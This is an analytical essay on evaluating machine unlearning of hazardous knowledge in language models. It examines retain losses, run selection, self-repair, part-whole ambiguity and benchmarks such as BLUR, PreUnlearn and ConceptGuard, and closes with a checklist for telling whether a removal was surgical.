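*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes a procedure that limits how far the retain loss can rise during unlearning. In runs on Llama-3.2-1B, the procedure pauses unlearning whenever the retain loss rises more than 0.05 above its starting value, and continues training on the retained text until the loss comes back down. If the loss rises by more than 0.1, the run is stopped and rejected. This is a sensible way to protect a model, but the retain loss will look stable in every run that survives, even if the model had been using the removed knowledge to process the retained text.

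Retain terms are now so common that *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds one to every method it compares, including those that originally had none.

Sometimes a retain term only stops the procedure from damaging weights unrelated to hazardous biology, which makes the intervention more selective. But it can also hide a dependence. If the original model used its hazardous knowledge to process some of the retained text, the retain term would train it to process that text another way. The final score would then hold steady, just as it would if the model had never depended on that knowledge.

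The retain loss probably doesn't fully explain CUT's steady MMLU score. It only compares activations on Wikitext and never trains the model to answer multiple-choice questions, so it affects MMLU only indirectly. It also failed to protect virology. Still, Li and colleagues saw relearning when the retain texts were more similar to the forget texts, which shows that a retain term can undo a removal.

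### Choosing runs by their scores

Most unlearning methods have several settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and researchers try many combinations before reporting one. If they choose the combination that best preserves $Y$, they can't treat the stability of $Y$ as a discovery, because they would have discarded the run if $Y$ had fallen.

The practice is common. In some of its experiments, *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) saves a copy of the model every 100 steps and keeps the one with the best performance on retained text, or the best general utility. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes a search of 50 trials per method, ranked by

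$$ES_\Delta = ES_R - ES_F$$

which is the score on the retain set minus the score on the forget set. The winner is the run in which the target fell furthest relative to everything else. That is the right choice for a developer who wants a useful model, but it also guarantees that the reported run will look as much as possible like evidence for separate capabilities. In one case, the top-ranked trial had forgotten too little, so the second-best trial took its place.

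Suppose a researcher tries 36 settings that lower MMLU scores by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and keeps the one with the smallest loss. If the losses follow a bell curve, that run will typically show no loss. If the variation is random, repeating the run would show a loss of about 3 points. If the settings really differ, the chosen run may be more precise than the others, or its harmful and beneficial side effects may happen to cancel out.

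Li and colleagues don't state the rule they used to choose hyperparameters, so it is unclear whether they selected on MMLU. For CUT, they searched over the layer, the number of updates (from 10 to 1,000) and the weight of the retain loss, which they set to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. They also searched 36 combinations each for LLMU and SSD. They plotted MMLU accuracy against WMDP accuracy across the search, and their stated goal was to lower WMDP accuracy while maintaining MMLU and MT-Bench, which suggests that MMLU influenced the choice. If it did, CUT's loss of 1.5 points is close to the smallest they could find rather than a typical result. Selection can't explain the much larger losses under LLMU and SSD, because favouring high MMLU scores would have made those losses look smaller.

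Tuning on one test and reporting results on another reduces this problem, but only to the extent that the tests differ. A run chosen for its performance on encyclopedia text will probably do well on MMLU for some of the same reasons.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a model can answer a question about how a virus spreads by using either its hazardous knowledge or what it learned from ordinary textbooks. Deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tried each deletion would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes that are each sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that overdetermination makes researchers systematically miss causes in neural networks, because the usual methods involve removing one component and checking whether the output changes.

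Mueller also warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects C, then C depends on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder is not why the hiker is alive. Similarly, knowledge of hazardous biology could affect some intermediate ability, and that ability could affect the MMLU score, without the score depending on that knowledge. A steady MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the intermediate ability was unaffected.

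When part of a network is removed, another part sometimes appears to take over its role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by how much its own output raised the score of the model's preferred next word. They also measured it by how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt, a form of ablation.

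They expected ablation to have the larger effect because it could also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts its effect was smaller. When they ablated certain attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, a later attention layer increased its contribution and compensated for part of the loss. Some other layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. The model had never been trained with parts of itself randomly switched off, so such training can't explain its resilience.

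*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation across several model families and sizes when individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, were ablated. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the ablation had removed.

The word "repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think something simpler is going on. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by controlled amounts. With the strength of the signal written as $\lambda$, the contribution of a later component $r$ was approximately

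$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it is reversed. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the undamaged model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair.

For example, suppose the main neurons add 10 points to the correct answer and a counterweight subtracts 4, for a net gain of 6. Removing the neurons' signal eliminates both contributions, so the answer loses 6 points. A researcher would then underestimate the neurons' direct contribution by 40 percent, even though nothing else in the network became active to replace them.

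Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well. However, they chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, and the four models did only one kind of task. The results are good evidence that counterweights exist, but they don't show that counterweights explain all self-repair.

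Compensation does not make an intervention fat-handed. If removing $X$ causes a later component to change in a way that keeps $Y$ steady, that change is part of the effect of $X$ on $Y$. An ablation that leaves $Y$ unchanged then correctly shows that $X$ has no net effect on $Y$ in that model. It does not show that the two are separate, because $X$ may have been contributing to $Y$ while something else offset it.

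How far these findings apply to unlearning is also uncertain. The experiments replaced activations while the model ran, without changing its weights. Unlearning changes the weights over many steps and usually targets a whole field of knowledge. It could damage the backup along with the original, or its retain term could strengthen the backup. Redundancy could explain a steady MMLU score after CUT, but the ablation studies don't establish that it does.

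### Tests that miss the loss

A test can only reveal losses in the abilities it measures. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* reports a sharp fall in MT-Bench scores under Gradient Difference. MMLU scores did not show this loss, perhaps because the test only requires the model to choose among four options.

Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing 12 unlearning methods. They found that MMLU did not fully capture excessive forgetting by methods such as NPO, and they recommend also testing models on questions that require a written answer. They also found that TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks that first train a model on the texts it will later have to forget, substantially lowered the models' ability to follow instructions before unlearning started. If an ability is already damaged, its score has less room to fall, so a steady score is weaker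 evidence that unlearning did not harm it.

The format of the questions can determine whether a loss appears. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, when tested on knowledge they were supposed to retain, models did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on true-or-false questions, and worst on fill-in-the-blank questions. Damaged models seem able to recognize correct answers that they can no longer produce. MMLU and WMDP are both multiple-choice, so they probably understate losses in what a model can write.

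A low starting score also makes a test insensitive, because the score has little room to fall. When Li and colleagues used CUT to unlearn physics from Zephyr-7B, the mathematics score fell only from 34.6 to 33.5 percent, which seems to show that physics and mathematics are largely separate. When they unlearned law, the jurisprudence score, which started much higher, fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent.

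But the mathematics score could fall only 9.6 points before reaching the level of guessing. It lost 11 percent of that margin, while jurisprudence lost 84 percent of its own. The difference is still large, but there were only a few hundred mathematics questions, so a change of a couple of points could easily be chance. The result therefore gives little reason to rule out a moderate dependence, and it is weaker still because the physics texts contained hardly any equations.

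Accuracy can also hide changes that stop short of a wrong answer. For each question, *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* calculates the margin

$$m = s(a^*) - \max_{a\neq a^*} s(a)$$

where $s(a)$ is the log probability of option $a$ and $a^*$ is the correct option. If unlearning reduces this margin from 3 to 0.5, the model still gets the question right and its accuracy doesn't change. A slightly harder version of the question might then defeat it.

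A change can have no effect on a test but a large effect elsewhere. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows this by adding a second input, which stands for context, to its artificial network. The network normally switches to a third answer, C, only when this input rises above 1, but after the intervention it switches at 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would not see the change. The paper calls such changes dormant and points out that nobody could test every context in which one might appear.

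### Bounding the effect

The best reply to these objections is that an imperfect experiment can still be informative. If the side effects of unlearning can only lower the MMLU score, then the effect of the lost biology can't be larger than the total loss. In the linear model, $\beta$ is then at most the measured ratio. The method with the smallest ratio gives the tightest limit, and for Zephyr-7B that method is CUT. On this reasoning, losing a point of hazardous biology lowers MMLU by at most 0.04 points, and losing the 36.2 points that CUT removed lowers it by at most 1.5. LLMU's much larger losses are consistent with this limit, because LLMU could have done any amount of damage in other ways.

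The limit assumes that nothing raised the MMLU score. If the retain loss added 3 points to MMLU, the loss without it would have been 4.5 points, and the limit would rise to 0.12. The limit is also too low if Li and colleagues chose CUT's settings partly for their high MMLU score, or if CUT suppressed some of the knowledge instead of removing it. If only half of the fall in the biology score came from lost knowledge, the limit would double to 0.08. These limits are all modest, so the claim that hazardous biology contributes little to the overall MMLU score holds even if the errors are fairly large.

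A lower bound requires a limit on the damage by other routes. In Zephyr-7B, CUT reduced the WMDP chemistry score from 44.2 to 40.5, although nobody had tried to remove chemistry. This 3.7-point drop is about a fifth of the original score's 19.2-point margin over guessing. If general damage took the same share of the virology margin, it would account for about 5 of the 29.5 points that virology lost. The remaining loss, roughly 24 points, would have to be related to the topic. But CUT may have damaged ordinary virology directly, and damage that close to the target would not show up in chemistry.

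A tight bound on the overall score can still allow a large loss in a single subject. Virology's 29.5-point loss lowers the overall score by 0.35 points. Several subjects the size of virology could depend completely on the removed knowledge without the overall loss exceeding the limit of 1.5 points.

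## When one capability is part of another

Hazardous virology is part of virology, so a model that loses it knows less virology by definition. Li and colleagues saw Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point drop in virology as unlearning too much, but the part of the drop that comes from losing hazardous virology isn't a side effect.

### Four reasons why two scores fall together

Suppose an unlearning run lowers a model's scores on tests of both hazardous and general virology. The model may have used its hazardous knowledge to answer some of the general questions, such as those about vaccines. The loss on vaccines is then collateral, since nobody targeted vaccines, but the intervention is still surgical because it affects those answers through the knowledge it targeted.

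Hazardous knowledge may instead be part of what the general test measures. If so, deleting it also lowers the general score, and reporting that drop as collateral loss counts the intended deletion twice.

The two tests may also share questions, possibly reworded. If the model forgets the answer to a shared question, both scores fall, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Removing the duplicates would prevent this.

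Finally, both scores may depend on some other ability, such as following technical prose about cells. Unlearning that damages this ability is fat-handed, and the loss on the general test is collateral.

A part of something is easy to mistake for a cause of it. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich quote the philosopher David Lewis's rule that a cause and its effect must not overlap. For example, speaking a whole sentence can't cause someone to speak its first half. Hazardous virology is part of virology, so by this rule it can't be a cause of virology as a whole. A researcher can ask whether it affects the *rest* of virology, but must first say what the rest is.

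### One score, several experiments

A related problem arises when the target itself has parts. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with total cholesterol, which in their example consists of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. They invent these risks:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
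|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when it sets a variable to a value without fixing the values of its underlying causes. Suppose someone with high total cholesterol has a 0.3 risk of heart disease. Lowering the total to medium by reducing LDL cuts the risk to 0.1, but lowering it to medium by reducing HDL raises the risk to 0.8. "Lower total cholesterol" could therefore mean either of two experiments, with opposite effects on risk.

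A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would produce one figure that depended on the drug, and the data wouldn't show that another drug could do the reverse. Observation doesn't help either. In the invented population, people with medium total cholesterol have a risk of about 0.61, because most of them have high LDL. Neither way of setting the total to medium gives that risk.

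An ambiguous manipulation can have a definite effect on one outcome and an indefinite effect on another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3. But the choice between them still affects the risk of another disease that only HDL causes, which has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low.

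Ambiguous manipulations also weaken null results. If researchers assume that all manipulations are unambiguous, the search method that Spirtes and Scheines use returns "no effect" for total cholesterol on the HDL disease. If they allow for ambiguity, it returns "can't tell".

"Lower biology knowledge" is ambiguous in the same way. In an invented example, a biology test covers virology and genetics equally, and a vaccine test depends on both:

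$$B = V + G, \qquad Y = 0.6V + 0.1G$$

Two deletions each lower the biology score $B$ by 20 points. The first removes only virology and lowers the vaccine score $Y$ by 12 points, and the second removes only genetics and lowers $Y$ by 2. Neither damages anything else. A researcher who recorded only $B$ and $Y$ would calculate a loss of 0.6 vaccine points per biology point for the first deletion and 0.1 for the second, and might conclude that the first was fat-handed.

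This could explain some of the differences between unlearning runs. Mistral-7B's ratio of TriviaQA loss to biology loss changed with the forget set, perhaps because the two forget sets removed different biology knowledge. This explanation is much less likely for LLMU's high ratio in Zephyr-7B, since the model's MT-Bench score shows that LLMU also did general damage.

Adjusting for a confounder can't fix an ambiguous variable. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong points out that holding one part of a total fixed turns the study into an experiment on the other part. If the parts have very different effects, he recommends replacing the total with its parts.

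Broad variables are easier to measure and can reveal general patterns, so he doesn't recommend always splitting them as finely as possible. Two habitats with equal biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity can still be a useful causal variable in a study of habitats with similar interactions. "Biology knowledge" might likewise be a good enough variable for comparing runs that use the same forget set and method.

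### Changing a part without changing the whole

A total can't change unless at least one of its parts does, but parts can change without changing the total. If LDL falls and HDL rises by the same amount, total cholesterol stays the same. Similarly, a model could lose 20 points in virology and gain 20 in genetics without any change in its biology score. But if only one part changes, the total must change too.

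Under Woodward's original definition of causation, showing that LDL affects heart disease seems to require changing LDL while holding fixed every other variable that isn't on the path between them. If the graph includes HDL and total cholesterol, this is arithmetically impossible, so LDL would not count as a cause of heart disease.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that such results come from mistakes about which variables should be held fixed. Under his relaxed definition, published in 2015, an intervention on $X$ may affect $Y$ either through $X$ or through a variable related to $X by definition or supervenience. One variable supervenes on others if it can't differ without a difference in them. Experimenters don't have to hold variables related to $X$ in these ways fixed, but they must still control for ordinary causes.

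The relaxed definition allows an intervention that deletes hazardous virology to also lower "virology knowledge" and "biology knowledge", since both include that knowledge. Direct damage to genetics still violates M4 if genetics affects the outcome, because nothing in the definition of genetics refers to viruses.

In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu rejects this solution. He argues that an experiment is inconclusive if it changes two things that could each explain the result, and that no argument about what researchers may legitimately ignore can make it conclusive. He also thinks the cholesterol example mixes a convention with a factual claim. Researchers may define total cholesterol however they like, even as half of LDL plus the fourth root of HDL, but they learn nothing about the body from the definition. The claim that all cholesterol in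 the blood is either LDL or HDL is about the body, so it needs evidence.

This debate is mainly about minds and brains, and the objection has less force for test scores. If a researcher defines a biology score as the sum of several subject scores, each subject score is part of the biology score by definition. But Baetu is right about claims that go beyond the scores. The claim that a model stores hazardous virology as part of a larger body of virology needs evidence, and a textbook that puts both under one heading doesn't provide it.

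### Fat-handedness as evidence of parthood

Some philosophers use fat-handedness to identify the parts of a mechanism. When someone touches a mimosa, the plant moves its leaves as certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The touch causes the movement, but the events in the cells are part of the movement.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that experimenters identify such parts by testing in both directions. Blocking the ions should change the movement, and touching the plant to make it move should change the ions. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the second experiment can't be surgical. The movement can't change without some change in the cells, so anything that causes the movement also causes a change there. If the movement doesn't itself cause that change, the touch must affect the cells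 by a path that doesn't go through the movement.

They make this failure part of their test. A set of parts constitutes the whole only if *every* intervention on the whole is a common cause of changes in the whole and at least one of those parts. A single experiment proves little, because one touch could affect two unrelated things. But if researchers keep looking and never find a way to move the leaves without affecting the cells, parthood explains why, while a coincidental common cause does not.

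Felipe Romero makes a similar proposal in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel reconstructs Romero's proposal as adding that every intervention on a part must also be a fat-handed intervention on the whole. Krickel objects that this is too strict, because some changes in a part make no difference to the whole.

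Krickel thinks the test can't identify individual parts without the extra condition. Suppose someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windshield. The windshield isn't part of the mechanism that makes the car go. But Baumgartner and Gebharter only require each intervention to affect at least one member of the set, so a set that already passes the test still passes when the windshield is added. Krickel also notes that nobody can test every possible intervention.

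In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) defend a version that requires the set to be minimal, so the windshield is excluded if the set would still pass without it. This deals with the hammer example, though they accept that the conclusion remains inductive, since a surgical cause of the whole might still be found.

Craver and colleagues instead count something as a component if it lies on the causal path between a mechanism's input and output. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this turns parthood into ordinary causation. Craver and colleagues' criterion suits language models fairly well, because the input is a question, the output is an answer, and a researcher can record every step between them. But it identifies components of the process of answering, while hazardous virology is part of virology as a subject.

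The fat-handedness test is nearly uninformative for subjects such as virology. If virology consists of a hazardous part and an ordinary part, any method that lowers a model's ability in virology must lower its ability in at least one of them, so the pair passes automatically. The result would be the same whether the model used its hazardous knowledge constantly or never. The test also assumes that parts occupy regions of space and time within the whole, but a body of knowledge may not occupy any particular region of a network.

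A more informative finding would be that every method that reduces a model's ability in ordinary virology also reduces its ability in hazardous virology. Neither ability is part of the other, so containment wouldn't explain why both fall. Both abilities might depend on the same weights, or the methods might all be too crude to separate them.

### Defining the target before counting the loss

A researcher must decide what counts as part of the target before measuring collateral loss. Dong shows that if one definition of $X$ includes the factors $A$, $B$ and $C$, another includes only $A$ and $B$, and $C$ affects the outcome, then the effect of $X$ has no single value. His example is race, which some people define biologically and others socially. Experts could disagree in the same way about whether facts about how viruses spread are hazardous. If those facts help a model answer questions about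 vaccines, the effect of removing "hazardous virology" on vaccine knowledge depends on whose definition the researcher uses, and a more precise deletion wouldn't settle which definition is right.

The collapse in Zephyr-7B's virology score is a success if the target is all of virology, but it is probably mostly collateral if the target is only knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. After correcting for guessing, the model could answer about 61 of the 166 questions before CUT, and afterwards it did no better than chance. For none of that loss to be collateral under the narrower definition, all 61 answers would have to be hazardous, which is hard to believe of introductory questions. A developer who chose the definition after seeing the scores could make the collateral loss as small as they liked by broadening the target.

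Hazardous virology can be only a small part of college biology. Under RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each answered seven fewer of the 144 questions correctly, or about nine forgotten answers each after correcting for guessing. Parthood or shared items could explain the entire drop if nine of the questions the models could answer before were about dangerous pathogens, but if none were, the loss would be collateral or due to chance. The percentage is the same either way, so telling these cases apart requires reading the questions, including any that mix hazardous and harmless content.

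Reading comprehension seems the clearest case, because knowing about viruses isn't part of being able to read. If the passage contains the answer, a model shouldn't need to know it already. So if reading scores fell after a model unlearned virology, the loss would normally be collateral, whether the model had been using its knowledge of viruses to understand the passages or the procedure had damaged its reading directly.

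Reading about viruses is the exception. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU made Llama-3.1-8B far worse at predicting even harmless text from the hazardous fields, so the model might also fail to understand a virology paper that a user pastes into the prompt. That failure would be collateral loss if the developer only wanted to remove stored facts, but part of the target if the developer wanted to stop the model from explaining such papers to anyone.

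## How to check whether a removal was surgical enough

A 30-point fall in one of MMLU's 57 subjects lowers the average subject score by only about 0.5 points. Reporting the subjects separately helps only if one of them covers whatever the procedure damaged. Since 2025, several groups have built tests for the losses that MMLU misses.

### Harmless questions close to the target

Botulinum toxin is a possible weapon, but as Botox it also treats migraines, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should still advise a patient about Botox. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce BLUR, a benchmark for cases where the forget set and retain set overlap. Most of BLUR's questions are cruder. Many join a forget question to an unrelated retain question, such as one about cloning a norovirus and one about Euler's theorem in number theory. For that pair, the score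 is the share of the original model's answer about Euler's theorem that reappears, in order, in the unlearned model's answer.

After gradient ascent on the WMDP texts, Zephyr-7B reproduced 23 percent of its original answers when given the retain question alone, but only 6 percent when given a forget question as well. Part of this drop isn't due to unlearning, since the original Zephyr also worded its answer about Euler's theorem differently when given both questions. Hu and colleagues don't report how much overlap the original model lost.

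Another BLUR test replaces one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term that is common in the unlearning texts. In one algebra question, "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme, replaces the number 2. The swap should make questions slightly easier. Accuracy rose or barely changed under most methods, but under RMU it fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent.

Algebra doesn't depend on virology, so RMU must have made the model worse at handling prompts that contain such terms. That violates Woodward's condition M2, because the intervention affects the score without going through the target. MMLU's virology questions are full of similar terms, so some of the collapse in virology scores under RMU probably has the same cause.

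Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They used a language model to write questions around keywords from the forget set, then discarded any that were answerable from the forget set. For Zephyr-7B after RMU, 105 questions remained. The average answer rating fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 out of 10 after it, and 45.7 percent of the unlearned model's answers received the lowest rating, which usually meant incomplete text or gibberish. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.4.

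After a version of NPO removed a different set of harmful texts from Mistral-7B, the model's MMLU score did not fall, but 31.7 percent of its answers to neighbouring questions received the lowest rating.

Ko and colleagues trained another model to write questions that the unlearned Zephyr would fail, and kept only the ones that had produced gibberish. Zephyr then failed 74 of the 75 questions in the final set. This 98.7 percent failure rate is the paper's most quoted figure, but it is unsurprising given how the questions were chosen. The search shows that such questions exist, but it can't show how common the damage is.

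Adding the failed questions to the retain set didn't solve the problem. With LLMU, 38.5 percent of neighbouring questions received the lowest rating at first. In three further rounds the share was 8.1, 65.2 and 27.6 percent, even though the retain set included 100 of the 161 questions each time. These rounds differed only in the rest of the retain set, so one unlearning run is weak evidence about what a method does.

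*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that also process images. Its questions mostly test text, and it does not establish whether unlearning pictures of weapons would make a model worse at recognizing tools.

### Losses at three distances

*PreUnlearn* measures how damage changes with distance from the target. It sorts Wikipedia passages into 10 topics and draws 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each. It measures perplexity before and after each unlearning run on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose on average by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same topic and 2.4 on the other topics. The three groups ranked in the same order in both models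 and with all three methods tested. The sizes of the increases differed greatly, and the two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set itself by a factor of 1.65 at most.

To compare runs of different strength, *PreUnlearn* divides the damage on an evaluation text by the damage on the forget set. If unlearning multiplies perplexity by $r_e$ on the evaluation text and by $r_f$ on the forget set, the ratio is

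$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

A perfectly selective removal has $\rho = 0$, and one that damages everything equally has $\rho = 1$. For Llama, the average factors give $\rho = 0.81$ for passages on the same topic and $\rho = 0.54$ for passages on other topics. By this measure, the passages on unrelated topics were damaged about half as much as the target.

*PreUnlearn* also tries to forecast $\rho$ before any unlearning. It fits standard regression models to 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, their variety and how far apart they are in meaning. Distance was the strongest single predictor, and unlearning did less damage to texts farther from the forget set. The forecasts were also somewhat accurate for topics not used to fit the regression.

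It is unclear how accurate the forecasts were. For UNDIAL, one of the gentler methods, *PreUnlearn* reports rank correlations between forecast and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another, for what appears to be the same test on Llama. A correlation of 0.59 would still be high enough for deciding which texts to test first, but not for replacing the tests, particularly for methods such as RMU, which the paper did not cover.

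### The same concept in harmful and harmless uses

Distance helps little when harmful and harmless questions concern the same concept. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses of 68 concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned models on both halves of every pair, then applied unlearning to the harmful half.

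They also trained a reference model on the harmless half alone, which is a rare opportunity to see what a model would be like if it had never encountered the forget set. A judge model rated answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness. Separation is the second rating minus the first. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
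|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but left the model less helpful than it had been before fine-tuning. RMU had the highest separation of the four unlearning methods on this model, but only half that of the reference model. Helpfulness after RMU was 0.07 below the fine-tuned model's and 0.15 below the reference model's, so the size of the collateral loss depends on which baseline is used.

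The reference model still has some harmful knowledge, since most of these concepts appeared in Llama's original training data. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model might also tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris describe their results both as averages over three random seeds and as single runs, which makes it hard to judge how much of the variation is due to chance.

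Which uses could be separated depended more on the concept and model than on the method. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

### An attempt at a narrower change

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect harmless uses by limiting which changes the procedure can make, using a projection as AlphaEdit and Wang and colleagues do. He takes the protected directions from the model's activations on the harmless questions that Kale and Harris paired with harmful ones. He protects enough directions to account for a chosen share of the activations' squared size, usually 95 percent. These directions take up about 8 percent of the dimensions in the layers he edits, on average, which seems to leave plenty of room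 for unlearning.

He then ran a limited form of gradient ascent on the WMDP cybersecurity texts. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmless questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100 → 100 |
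| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

In the first three models, the cybersecurity score barely changed. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests did fall from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, but Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusing and does not erase the facts. Of the four models, only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge. It lost 77 percent of its margin over guessing on cybersecurity and 73 percent on MMLU, so the removal was hardly selective.

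The last column alone would not have shown this, because it measures whether the model complies with harmless requests, not whether its answers are right. Granite's compliance score rose even though it lost 20 points on MMLU. The projection may still reduce damage to harmless activations, but these results don't show that it protects the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

### A checklist

None of the checks below can establish on its own that a removal was surgical, but together they cover most of the ways it could fail Woodward's conditions. Besides M2, those conditions include M3, that the choice of intervention must not depend on other causes of the outcome, and M4, that the intervention must not directly change those causes.

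| Check | Violation it can reveal | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at graded distances from the target | Direct damage to neighbouring knowledge (M4) | *PreUnlearn*; Ko and colleagues, for near neighbours |
| Sham removal of an unrelated topic, equal in size | Damage that the procedure does whatever the topic (M2, M4) | Not used as a control in these studies, though *PreUnlearn* has suitable data |
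| Dose-response curve | Losses that don't follow the fall in the target (M2, M4) | Partly, in Li and colleagues' plots of MMLU against WMDP |
| Several methods with different side effects | Damage peculiar to one method (M2, M4) | Ko and colleagues; Kale and Harris, mainly to rank methods |
| Fluency and format controls | Loss of the ability to answer (M2) | Hu and colleagues; Feng and colleagues |
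| Tolerance fixed in advance | Choosing runs by their results, which can break M3 | Not in these studies |

One check is a sham removal, which means using the same method to unlearn an unrelated topic, such as medieval architecture, and measuring how far the biology scores fall. This shows how much of the loss comes from applying the method at all, whatever the topic. Some surgical trials use a similar control, in which patients get an incision but not the operation itself.

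The runs in *PreUnlearn* can serve as sham controls, because each removal targets one topic and not the other nine. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 3.6 points on the topic of the forget set and by 2.9 points on other topics, so only about 0.7 points of the drop was specific to the topic. Without this comparison, a reader might attribute all 3.6 points to a connection between the forgotten passages and the rest of their topic.

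A sham removal needs to match the real one in strength as well as in the number of texts. Researchers could match the two on how far the weights moved or on how far each target score fell. Even a well-matched sham can't rule out direct damage confined to topics near the real target, because unlearning a distant topic such as architecture wouldn't cause that damage. A second sham on a closer topic, such as botany, would help rule it out.

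**Dose-response curves.** A broad score that starts to fall before hazardous knowledge does, or keeps falling once that knowledge is gone, would be a warning sign, because losing the knowledge should not cause either drop. But two scores that decline together are weak evidence of a surgical removal. Ronchetti tested Granite with two versions of his method at three levels of protection. In all six cases, the model lost between 1.6 and 2.0 MMLU points for every point it lost on cybersecurity.

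The 20-point loss probably comes from general damage that grew in proportion to the intended damage. Losing hacking knowledge can't plausibly explain a drop that large on a test that mostly covers subjects such as law, medicine and history, even though the relationship is regular enough to look causal. To separate the two effects, the runs have to vary both in strength and in how much damage they do beyond the target.

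One check is to repeat the removal with different methods. If two methods with different side effects produce the same collateral loss, those side effects are less likely to explain it. The comparison of MMLU points lost per biology point was a rough version of this check. LLMU, NPO and plain gradient ascent all lower the probability of the forget-set text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and RMU, which changes activations.

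**Fluency and format.** The format of a test can change how much damage a removal appears to have done. After gradient ascent on the WMDP texts, Zephyr-7B still scored 57.8 percent on MMLU. Hu and colleagues also had it write answers to ordinary college questions, then measured how improbable those answers were under the original model. Their perplexity was 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model's own answers. The written answers alone would suggest that general knowledge had collapsed, even though the MMLU score showed almost no loss.

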